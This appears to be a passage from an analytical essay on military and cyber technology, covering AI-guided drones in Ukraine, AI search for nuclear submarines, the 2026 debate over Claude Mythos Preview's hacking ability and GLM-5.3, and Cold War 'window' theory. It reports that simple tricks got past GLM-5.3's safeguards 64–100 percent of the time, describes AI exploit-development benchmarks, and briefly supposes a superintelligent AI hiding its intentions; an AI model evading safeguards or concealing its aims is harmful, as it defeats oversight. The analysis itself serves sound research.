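The table suggests that Ukraine's air defense as a whole took about six weeks to match what some units had achieved by late October. New methods often take longer to spread. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) contrasts Ukraine's hundreds of firms and volunteer groups, which work directly with frontline units, with Russia's centralized system. A Columbia SIPA (2026) study of the Ukrainian government's defense technology marketplace reports that more than 1,500 units can buy their own equipment. A unit can therefore get a new defense without waiting for headquarters, but a neighboring unit may buy a different one or none.

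Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that nearly every Ukrainian brigade has its own research laboratory, but that Ukraine has struggled to scale up what works. A Ukrainian quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Ukraine's military overachieves* says that Russia usually takes up to six months to put a Ukrainian solution into wide use, and does so better than Ukraine. Russia has bottlenecks too. The Institute for the Study of War cites a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv that still faced mostly radio-controlled drones in late 2025, because Russia lacked operators trained to fly cable-controlled ones.

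Interceptors also depend on radar. Molloy explains that without it, operators struggle to find distant targets in darkness or fog. A factory can deliver thousands of interceptors before the army has enough radars and trained crews to use them well.

### What AI guidance changes

AI gives drones another way to get past jamming. A pilot flies the drone by radio until the target appears on camera, then marks it on the screen. Software on the drone finds the same object in each new image and steers toward it, even if the radio link fails. This helps most near the target, where jamming is often strongest. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), one pilot says he could not have hit what looked like a tank 20 kilometers away without the software.

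The American think tank CSIS reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that AI guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of about 1.3 drones for each success instead of about seven. Training takes between half an hour and a day, so more soldiers can use the drones. The estimate may be optimistic, because CSIS interviewed manufacturers as well as soldiers, and a success could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

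A soldier quoted by Euromaidan Press was less impressed, calling AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that had trouble with moving vehicles. An industry figure in the same article considered fiber-optic cable far more effective. Drones controlled by cable already get past jammers, so comparing AI-guided drones with ordinary radio drones overstates how much AI adds. But an AI-guided drone doesn't have to carry a heavy spool of cable or keep the cable from snagging on trees.

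Ukraine adopted AI guidance gradually. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-equipped drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that the technology became widespread on short-range drones in 2025. Drones able to reach supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front followed in 2026. The short-range drones therefore gave Russian commanders months of warning, but the longer-range ones still hit many convoys.

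AI had contributed much less to air defense by then. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones since November. Russia was launching thousands of drones a month, so Ukraine's high interception rate that spring came almost entirely from other methods.

### Could AI find hidden nuclear missiles?

A country can protect its nuclear missiles by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them on submarines and trucks. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that advances in computing have weakened both methods. Accurate missiles can destroy silos, and better sensors can find launchers that could once stay hidden. In the earlier silo example, cutting the CEP from 250 meters to 100 would raise one arriving warhead's chance of destroying the silo from 63 percent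 to over 99 percent.

AI could matter most in the search for hidden launchers. Radar satellites can take images at night and through clouds, but they produce more than people can study. Software could pick out vehicles of the right size, compare their positions over time and check them against intercepted radio signals. It could also search recordings from many underwater microphones for the sound of a submarine. Several faint noises that fit the same course might reveal the submarine's position, even though one alone would be weak evidence.

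AI might also discover new ways to search for submarines. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists identifying undersea vehicles among the problems where a proposed solution is easy to check. AI systems could then try thousands of ideas, even if most fail. A navy could test these ideas on recordings of its own submarines, whose positions it knows, although an opponent's submarines might sound different.

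Generous and colleagues, writing for the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they cautioned that a country that made one would probably keep it secret.

A truck-mounted launcher can also move after it is detected and before a missile arrives. At 60 kilometers an hour, it can travel 30 kilometers during a half-hour missile flight, so it could end up anywhere within an area of about 2,800 square kilometers. If a warhead destroys launchers within 5 kilometers, it covers about 79 square kilometers, and the attacker would need at least 36 warheads to cover the whole area. Roads and terrain would limit where the launcher could go, which would shrink that area. An attacker who could track the launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight might need only one warhead.

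*AI and ISR*, an essay on AI and surveillance, cites researchers who think that a moderately sized group of radar satellites could watch most likely launch areas almost continuously. That may not be enough, because missile trucks can use the areas or moments the satellites miss and hide in tunnels, forests or buildings the rest of the time.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose software examines a million vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. If it recognizes 99 percent of the launchers and mislabels 1 percent of everything else, it will report 99 real launchers and about 10,000 false ones. A second check, with errors independent of the first, would cut the false ones to about 100. Decoys built to resemble launchers could fool both checks, because they would cause the same error each time.

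The ocean gives submarines much more room. A patrol area of 10 million square kilometers, about the size of Canada, would take about 32,000 sensors to cover if each could detect a submarine within 10 kilometers. An attacker could instead watch ports and narrow straits, then try to follow submarines as they leave. That needs far fewer sensors, but the defender can guard those places and check whether anyone is following.

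### Finding one submarine and finding them all

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly all of the victim's nuclear launchers within minutes, before the victim can respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that the attacker would have to track the launchers in real time until the strike hits them. Success against one submarine is weak evidence that an attacker could destroy a whole fleet.

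Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each, independently of the others:

chance of finding all ten = 0.9^10 ≈ 35 percent

An attacker with a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines misses one on average and has a 65 percent chance of missing at least one. To have a 90 percent chance of finding all ten, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance of finding each.

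After finding a submarine, the attacker must follow it until the strike and then destroy it. If each of these three steps has a 90 percent chance of success, the chance of destroying one submarine is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent, and the chance of destroying all ten is about 4 percent. One surviving submarine could be devastating, since an American missile submarine carries about 20 missiles, each able to carry several warheads.

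The result changes if the submarines share a weakness. Perhaps they all have the same noisy pump, or AI has learned to predict the patrol routes that one headquarters assigns. Suppose the attacker's method has a 90 percent chance of finding all ten submarines and a 10 percent chance of finding none. The chance of finding any particular submarine is still 90 percent, but the chance of finding all ten rises from 35 percent to 90 percent.

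An attacker could partly test such a method in peacetime by tracking submarines without attacking them. Satellite photographs of ports would show roughly how many submarines were at sea, and therefore how many the attacker had failed to track. But tracking them wouldn't show whether a simultaneous attack would work. The defender might also notice the tracking and change its submarines' routes.

Smaller nuclear powers are more exposed because an adversary has fewer targets to find. Britain relies entirely on submarines to deliver its nuclear weapons and normally keeps at least one at sea. If only one is at sea, an adversary with a 90 percent chance of finding it has the same chance of finding Britain's whole force at sea. The United States also has silos and bombers, so a flaw common to all its submarines would not expose all of its nuclear weapons.

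Better missile defense would make the attacker's task easier. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could improve detection, missile guidance and missile defense together, so an attacker could tolerate a less complete first strike. Even so, if one surviving submarine fired 80 warheads and the defense stopped 90 percent, eight would get through.

Scholars disagree about how much uncertainty deters an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's defense research institute NIDS, describes an optimistic view in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Lieber and Press are more worried. More than a decade before their 2017 article, they warned that the United States could "conceivably" disarm Russia or China, according to a review from ISSF,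 a forum for security scholars. No country has attempted such a strike, which is consistent with the optimists' view but doesn't show that every nuclear force would survive one.

### Replacing a vulnerable force

Generous and colleagues report that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will replace America's current missile submarines, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, not counting earlier design work. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. If a rival discovered in 2027 how to find the new submarines, a replacement begun that year and built on the same schedule would arrive in 2038.

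The rival might also need years to use its discovery. A method that requires new satellites or thousands of underwater sensors would give the defender time to see them being installed. The most dangerous discovery would be software that gets more information from sensors already in place. The rival could start using it within weeks, perhaps without any visible sign.

Until new hardware arrived, the defender would have to change how it used its existing forces. It could send submarines to different waters, slow them down to reduce noise, or put bombers on alert. The right response would depend on how the rival was finding the submarines. For example, moving submarines away from underwater microphones may not help against a satellite that can detect them across the whole ocean.

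Some of these measures are hard to sustain. Keeping more submarines at sea tires crews and delays repairs, so a navy might keep this up for months but probably not for 11 years. A defender could gain more time by installing quieter parts or decoys during scheduled maintenance, if those changes addressed the weakness.

Others would build more flexibility into nuclear forces beforehand. A study presented in NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* recommends emphasizing innovation over replacing Cold War systems with newer versions. Generous and colleagues doubt that changes to existing systems could always fix weaknesses that AI finds. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that one discovery can't defeat them all, but acknowledge that this could provoke a destabilizing arms race.

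## Were the 2026 warnings about AI hacking justified?

The people who warned about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were right that AI had become much better at writing attacks and that this ability would soon spread. An open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview's ability in under five months, sooner than a security executive at Anthropic had estimated. Attacks increased that fall, but reports through early December did not describe the disaster some people had predicted. It is hard to tell whether defenders prevented one or none was coming.

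### The April predictions

Anthropic announced the model on April 7, along with Project Glasswing. The company wrote that other developers would soon have similar abilities, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, by the AI writer Lambert (2026), quotes this and two other reactions from the same week. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote, "It would be chaos," and expected the model to give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software.

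None of the three gave a date or estimated the damage. "Before long" could mean three months or three years, and a statement that something could be severe is still true if nothing happens.

Jason Clinton, the Anthropic security executive, estimated that open models would match Mythos Preview in 7 to 10 months and that about 18 hard months would follow. Counting from April 7, open models would catch up between early November 2026 and early February 2027, and the hard period would end between May and August 2028. The lag he estimated was longer than the 4 to 7 months AISI measured for earlier models, which was reasonable for an unusually large advance.

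On April 28, Chmura (2026) made a less dramatic forecast that was easier to check. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, she predicted that attackers would probably make more use of known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months. She expected this to raise the risk of large-scale disruption and data breaches. She specified the kind of attack that would increase, but not the size of the increase.

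### Was the model as good as Anthropic said?

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* compared Anthropic's claims with the public evidence. It distinguished finding flaws from exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

Epoch's researchers combined the results of about 15 hacking tests into an index of exploit development and drew a straight trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A planner relying on the trend would have expected such a model around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 based on the confidence interval. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

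Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, yet its release caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons for the similar scores. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one defenders received in April. Many tests were also too easy, so both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a clear difference between the models.

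The evidence on finding flaws was less conclusive, because no public test was hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch's researchers instead counted the serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organizations. The count was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. Bogaart and colleagues put the June figure at around 1,500 flaws, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

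Spending on the search for flaws rose at the same time, which could explain much of the increase in flaws found. Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI had its own program. Companies might have found many of the same flaws by spending as much on an older model.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an old model and a new one the same code and budget. Suppose the old model finds 30 real flaws and the new one finds 40, which makes the new model 1.33 times as productive. If the total number of flaws found rose to 3.6 times the baseline, extra spending and effort would account for the remaining factor of 2.7.

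The file-transfer tool curl allows a small comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier AI tools, several of which its maintainers had already used to search it for flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is among the most heavily checked programs, so the result may not apply to ordinary software. Mozilla rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

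Epoch AI concluded that the advance in exploit development was real. The model's main advantages over earlier ones in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and identified the important flaws more reliably. Both still help defenders, who have far more reports than they can check.

### When an open-weight model caught up

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. That put the release at about August 28, which is consistent with Lambert's statement on October 6 that the weights had been out for more than a month. August 28 was about 4.7 months after April 7 and ten weeks before Clinton's earliest date.

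Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up depends on the test. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview built 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GLM-5.3 also scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws, narrowly beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But Epoch AI had warned in June that the best models were close to the highest meaningful score on CyberGym, so a narrow win there is weak evidence that GLM-5.3 had caught up.

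GLM-5.3 did less well on broader measures. It scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's hacking index, and GPT-5.5 scored below Mythos Preview. AsiaOne reports that GLM-5.3 also trailed the leading models in tests of multi-stage attacks. Clinton's estimate was therefore too long for exploit development, but it could still prove right for hacking ability as a whole.

Anthropic's prediction that AI hacking ability would spread came true. Fasano and colleagues wrote on September 29 that the models Anthropic had warned about "have now arrived". CAISI had separately found GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable of hacking, and in Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

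### What attackers did that fall

The first weeks after the release were fairly quiet. In mid-September, Sanabria wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that criminals were clearly using AI to improve deceptive emails, copy websites and carry out parts of attacks. But he had seen no increase in attacks using zero-days, flaws for which no patch exists yet. He attributed this to criminals still doing well with flaws that were years old. By October 6, according to Blanco, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. That is weak evidence of safety, because victims may take weeks to notice an intrusion and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used.

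In October, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one affecting GitLab, a service programmers use to store and share code. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were under strain. He also mentions a major security incident at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but gives it little weight because such exchanges have a long history of hacks. A wave of disclosures can be good news, since it may mean that defenders found the flaws before attackers did.

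CyberScoop's November 2026 article *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3, although attackers who bought resold access to a closed model didn't need it. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

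Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*, also from November. In the spring, the regulator received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the share is unknown. There may also have been fewer attacks than reports, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many of its customers to report a breach.

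On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's December article *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...*. The warning is better evidence of hostile intent than of harm, because attackers can target a power company without causing a power cut.

One statistic seems to point the other way. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, from November, reports more than 100,000 recorded flaws by the middle of that month, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent. A steady share of a doubled total is still a doubled number:

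1.4% of 100,000 = 1,400 exploited flaws

1.4% of 50,000 = 700 exploited flaws

The share of flaws that attackers exploited would have had to fall by half for the number of exploited flaws to stay the same. Even that number is a poor measure of harm, because attackers may use one flaw once and another against thousands of companies. It also omits attacks that need no software flaw, such as those using stolen passwords.

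Of the April forecasts, Chmura's fits these reports best. Attacks increased, but if good practice would have stopped nearly all of them, attackers were mostly relying on weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. That is a serious problem for a hospital with old software, but it is much milder than what Wiblin and Mowshowitz feared.

### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the best-known case that the warnings were exaggerated. In his October 6 post, he argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos Preview, and that more than a month later there was little public evidence of change. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing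 trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. In his view, critics of open models had made a testable prediction that was on course to be wrong.

He returned to the subject on October 30, after the wave of disclosures. He still largely stood by the argument but was "nervous about it", and noted that he was not a security expert. He now expected the software industry to go through an expensive, forced change in how it works. He admitted that he should have defined "fine", and thought it was too weak a word for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence. He contrasted a world where technology companies have to work extra hard with one where public infrastructure goes down.

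This was less of a reversal than it may seem. His earlier response to the model, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, had already granted that the threat to computer systems was far more tangible than previous fears about open models.

Lambert is right that a working attack is only one step toward harm. His example is Epoch's Firefox attack, which works only if someone sets up a malicious website and attracts victims to it.

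His argument is weakest where it compares April with August. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had been preparing for almost five months, and Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's participants had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. If criminals had had an open Mythos in April, none of those flaws would have been fixed yet, so a quiet September doesn't show that April would have been quiet too. But the head start may have helped less than the number of flaws found suggests, because by November open-source maintainers still had not fixed most of the flaws reported to them.

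### Good preparation can look like a false alarm

If a warning leads people to protect themselves, the attack may fail or never happen, and the warning then looks mistaken. A period without successful attacks is therefore weaker evidence against the warning than it seems.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the danger was real and that it was a false alarm. If it was real but defenders prepared well, the chance of a quiet fall was 70 percent. If it was a false alarm, the chance was 90 percent. After a quiet fall, the chance that it was a false alarm is:

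0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 56 percent

That is hardly more than the 50 percent this person started with. But the same person could look only at organizations that did nothing to prepare, which had just a 20 percent chance of a quiet fall if the danger was real. If their fall was quiet anyway, the chance of a false alarm rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent.

Organizations that ignored the warning are therefore the most informative. Researchers could compare them with similar organizations that responded, or compare programs that Glasswing's participants searched with programs they didn't. These comparisons can exaggerate the benefit of preparing, because attackers who fail at a protected company may move on to an unprotected one.

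The British agency's findings provide rough evidence of this kind. If good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, the danger was real for organizations that lacked it. But a company that already had good practice in March would have been just as safe without Anthropic's warning, so the findings don't show how much the warning helped.

People also disagree about how much evidence to wait for. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can wait for proof of harm from criminals with open models, because the damage would be visible and might amount to some billions of dollars. The essay contrasts this with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

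The argument for waiting for more evidence is stronger for some decisions than for others. A government could wait before restricting open models, although it couldn't recall those already released. A hospital that needs more than a year to replace its software has to start before there is proof that attackers are coming. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the limits on access to Mythos excessive and likely to harm security in the long run. Someone could agree with that and still think Anthropic's warning was a good reason to install patches faster.

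### Who gains from alarm and who gains from reassurance

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. AI companies have a motive for it, since calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is very capable. Anthropic's September warning was about a competitor's product, GLM-5.3, and compared its safeguards with those of Claude models, which withstood the tricks used on GLM-5.3. In August, Brockman warned about an open model due at the end of the month and recommended several OpenAI products for defense, though he said competitors' tools were also worth considering. He also wrote that a July incident showed OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks.

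Security companies also benefit when customers are worried, because they sell protection. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks. That may be true, but it also gives customers a reason to buy AI-based security from companies like this one.

Other companies benefit when the warnings seem less serious. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that the security firm Aisle claimed its AI tools were already beating Mythos in several tests. Customers who believe this have less reason to want access to Mythos and more reason to hire Aisle. The firm also said that small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognizing a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program, so the two claims should be checked separately.

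Z.ai had reasons to present open models as safe enough to release and its own model as powerful. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. Z.ai would be hurt if the public believed open models were too dangerous. But by delaying for two weeks, it also signalled to customers that the model was powerful and the company careful.

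Reassuring forecasts can also be wrong. In June the head of another company, SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data to develop a competitive frontier model. GLM-5.3 appeared two months later. It didn't lead in every respect, but anyone who had relied on that forecast would have been badly prepared for its hacking ability.

As with the Air Force's Cold War estimates, a motive to exaggerate doesn't settle whether a claim is true. Readers who dismissed Anthropic's whole announcement as marketing would have missed a real advance in exploit development, although extra spending may explain part of the success in finding flaws.

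### How to test a warning

A useful warning identifies who could attack whom, gives a date and something to measure, and rests on evidence that outsiders can check. Afterward, somebody has to compare it with what happened.

The consulting firm Booz Allen came close with its Cyber Weapon Index. Sanabria explains that in one of the index's two tests, models look for flaws in programs without seeing the source code, and in the other they try to take over a simulated corporate network. In September two models, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, could reliably take over the network. Three others, including the open-weight GLM-5.2, sometimes succeeded. The firm estimated that all models would master both tests within six months, or by about March 2027.

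This forecast has a date and a measure, but anyone scoring it would first have to decide which models "all" includes. It also provides little information about victims. Sanabria assumes the simulated network had no active defenders, and he notes that the results leave out the cost of running the models. He thought even tens of thousands of dollars might discourage criminals.

The table applies the same questions to the year's other forecasts.

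| Forecast | Date | What to measure | Attackers or targets | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: similar abilities will spread | "not long" | Not stated | Possibly careless or hostile developers and users | Came true in about five months for exploit development |
| Anthropic: the consequences could be severe | None | Not stated | Economies, public safety, national security | Impossible to score |
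| Clinton: open models will match Mythos Preview | 7–10 months | No agreed test | Not stated | Too slow for exploit development, undecided for other skills |
| Clinton: a hard period will follow | About 18 months | Not stated | Not stated | Too early |
| Chmura: more exploitation of known flaws | "next months" | Direction, but no amount | Widely used software | Probably right |
| Lambert: an open Mythos would have been fine | April 2026 | "Fine", at first undefined | Society in general | Impossible to score directly |

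A better forecast might be a 30 percent chance that, by the end of June 2027, cyberattacks will force at least ten American hospitals to turn away ambulances in a single month. Outsiders could check this against hospital records and news reports. They wouldn't need to prove that the attackers used AI, which is often the hardest fact to establish. To judge AI's effect, they would compare the number of hospitals affected with the numbers from earlier years.

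Forecasters often score such statements by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. With a forecast of 30 percent:

score if it happens = (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49

score if it doesn't = (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

Someone who had given the event a 90 percent chance would score 0.01 if it happened and 0.81 if it didn't. One result can be luck, so the scores become informative only over many forecasts. If someone gives each of 20 separate disasters a 10 percent chance, they should expect about two to happen. If two do, the other 18 warnings weren't mistakes.

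The same scoring works for reassurances. If "fine" means that no attack shuts down a city's water or electricity for more than a week before the end of 2027, Lambert and the people who disagree with him could each give that a probability.

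## Does belief in a window make rivals race or strike first?

Fear of a window has helped start wars, especially when leaders expected their own country to weaken. But many windows have passed without an attack, including the one Americans feared around 1980. That fear still strengthened the case for accurate new American missiles, which put Soviet silos in real danger. The fear also made firing on warning of an attack look more attractive.

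### Why a declining state might fight now

Suppose two countries are disputing a territory worth 100 units. One is getting weaker, with a 60 percent chance of winning the territory in a war today but only a 30 percent chance in ten years. War costs each side 10 units, so fighting now is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the declining country. If it waits, the rising country could expect to get 70 − 10 = 60 by fighting, so the rising country won't accept less than 60 in a settlement. That leaves at most 40 for the declining country, so it does better by fighting now.

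A permanent split of 55 to 45 in the declining country's favor would be better for both. The rising country would get only 40 − 10 = 30 from a war today. But once it is stronger, nothing stops it from demanding 60 after all, and the declining country knows this. The political scientist James Fearon analyzed this difficulty, known as a commitment problem, in *Rationalist explanations for war*. In this simple case, which ignores what each side enjoys in the meantime, fighting now pays if:

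value of the territory × (chance of winning now − chance later) > total cost of war to both sides

Nuclear weapons weaken the case for striking first because retaliation would be so destructive. If an attacker would lose 100 times the value of the territory in retaliation, even a 1 percent chance of it cancels the gain from certain victory. To strike first, a nuclear state would have to believe that it could escape retaliation or that its rival was about to attack anyway.

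### Van Evera's account

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera made windows part of a general theory of war in *Causes of War*. He uses "window" for any period when a state's relative power is falling or about to fall, and he identifies seven ways that windows make war more likely.

| Effect | Example |
|---|---|
| The declining state attacks before it gets weaker | Japan attacked the United States in 1941 |
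| It takes more risks in diplomacy | Germany backed a strike on Serbia in 1914, knowing that a wider war might follow |
| It doubts that the rising state will keep agreements | Japanese leaders expected the United States to break any deal once it was stronger |
| The rising state expects an attack and may move first | Russia mobilized early in 1914, partly because it thought Germany wanted war before Russia finished rearming |
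| The rising state hides its aims | Hitler spoke of securing peace in 1933, while Germany was still weak |
| Negotiators run out of time | The United States went to war in 1812 just as Britain was giving in to its main demand |
| The newly strong state demands more than the weakened one will give | Germany wanted a larger empire before the First World War |

A false belief in a window has the same effects as a real window. Van Evera thinks large windows are rare but governments often imagine them. He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of real or imagined windows. A window is less dangerous if the declining state can find allies or rebuild its strength, or if the two sides have little to fight about.

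Japan in 1941 shows several of the effects at once. Its navy had an advantage in the Pacific that American shipbuilding would end between 1942 and 1944. Then the United States cut off Japan's oil, leaving it with two years' supply at most. The head of the naval staff warned that "we are getting weaker. By contrast, the enemy is getting stronger." Japan's leaders set a deadline for deciding on war, and one general opposed exploring a compromise because it would take too long. Their top policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could defeat a country with ten times its industrial power.

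The oil embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but it gave Japanese leaders a reason to hurry. Van Evera suspects that a delay until spring 1942 might have prevented the war, because Japan was counting on a German victory that looked doubtful by then.

### Do states usually jump?

In *Windows of opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow doubted that states usually take advantage of such windows. Germany's behavior before the First World War gives some reason for this doubt. Germany did not attack in 1905, when Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, and so could have done little to help its ally France. It went to war in 1914, when Russia was much stronger and German generals feared that it would soon be stronger still.

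The United States also considered a nuclear first strike but didn't launch one. According to The American Prospect (1994), military and intelligence leaders presented plans for such a strike to President Kennedy in July 1961. Some of them apparently believed that a window of outright American missile superiority would be open in late 1963. In a later briefing, Kennedy heard that a Soviet response could kill 30 million Americans, and he concluded that preemption was "not possible for us".

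Van Evera's evidence and Lebow's doubts are compatible because they concern different probabilities. Van Evera mostly looks at wars and finds leaders who talked about windows. This evidence doesn't show how often windows lead to war, because it leaves out the windows that passed peacefully. Suppose historians found 180 periods with windows, of which 9 ended in war, and 200 periods without windows, of which 1 did. Nine of the ten wars would involve a window, yet 95 percent of windows would pass without war. The risk of war would still be ten times as high with a window (5 percent) as without one (0.5 percent). Van Evera acknowledges that collecting such figures for all of history would be a massive job, and relies on three detailed cases instead.

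Lebow later criticized deterrence theory for assuming that states mainly look for opportunities. He and Janice Gross Stein argued that leaders often challenge a rival because they feel vulnerable abroad or are in trouble at home. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 fit that view, since fear of decline moved their leaders more than the prospect of an easy victory. If this view is generally right, frightening a rival may be more dangerous than showing it a weakness.

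Another political scientist, Robert H. Johnson, attacked the American belief itself in *Periods of Peril* (1983), placing the missile window in a series of similar alarms. In 1950 a government paper written mainly by Paul Nitze treated 1954 as the year of greatest danger. Nitze also served on the 1957 panel that warned of critical vulnerability by the end of 1959. None of the predicted attacks came. American rearmament may have helped prevent them, so this record doesn't prove that every warning was wrong. But a government that keeps expecting its most dangerous year to be a few years away may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Van Evera cites a presidential study group that argued in 1953 that "time has been working against us" and recommended an aggressive political strategy despite "a substantial risk of general war".

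### What the missile scare led to

The United States responded to the window by building weapons, not by attacking the Soviet Union. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* describes the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s as largely a reaction to the Soviet missile program. According to the article, the vulnerability debate opened the way for the MX, the submarine-launched Trident II and eventually President Reagan's missile defense program.

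The first plan for the MX missile was meant to make it hard to hit. Von Hippel describes how transporters would have moved 200 missiles among 5,000 shelters, on 8,000 miles of special roads, so that Soviet planners couldn't tell which shelters were occupied. An attacker would have needed 5,000 warheads to hit every shelter once, or 25 for each missile. Nevada and Utah, the states chosen for the project, rejected it.

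The Pentagon eventually put 50 MX missiles in Minuteman silos. Each carried ten warheads, which an attacker could hope to destroy with two of its own, so the MX was both a greater threat and a more tempting target than the missile it replaced. The 50 missiles had enough warheads to aim two at each of 250 Soviet silos. In 1986 the Soviet Union had 278 large SS-18 missiles with ten warheads each, so a successful strike on 250 of them would have destroyed 2,500 warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine had predicted that the MX would eventually threaten more than 70 percent of the payload of the Soviet strategic force. The United States built far fewer MX missiles than the 200 it once planned, but the more numerous warheads of the Trident II added to the danger from 1990.

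Missile defense could look threatening for a related reason. A shield too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

### Launching on warning

A cheaper way to keep missiles from being destroyed in their silos is to launch them before the attack arrives. This policy, launch on warning, relies on satellites and radar to detect incoming missiles. It leaves a president only minutes to decide whether the warning is real.

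Interest in launch on warning dates to the late 1950s, long before the missile scare, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified records. But the belief that silos were vulnerable made the policy harder to reject. In 1970 Nitze called it "inexcusably dangerous" in a crisis, and added that the United States could be forced to adopt it if an attack on the Minuteman missiles merely seemed theoretically possible.

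On October 1, 1979, planners added an option to launch under attack to the American war plan. A White House adviser, William Odom, objected that the warning systems weren't good enough and that many of the American missiles would hit silos the Soviets had already emptied. On November 9, the North American air defense command received a false warning of a Soviet attack. Some officials wanted to keep Moscow guessing whether the United States would use the option. Supporters also thought it would deter an attack by making the result less certain. In a 1978 study, the Pentagon had accepted that argument but said a president shouldn't have to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

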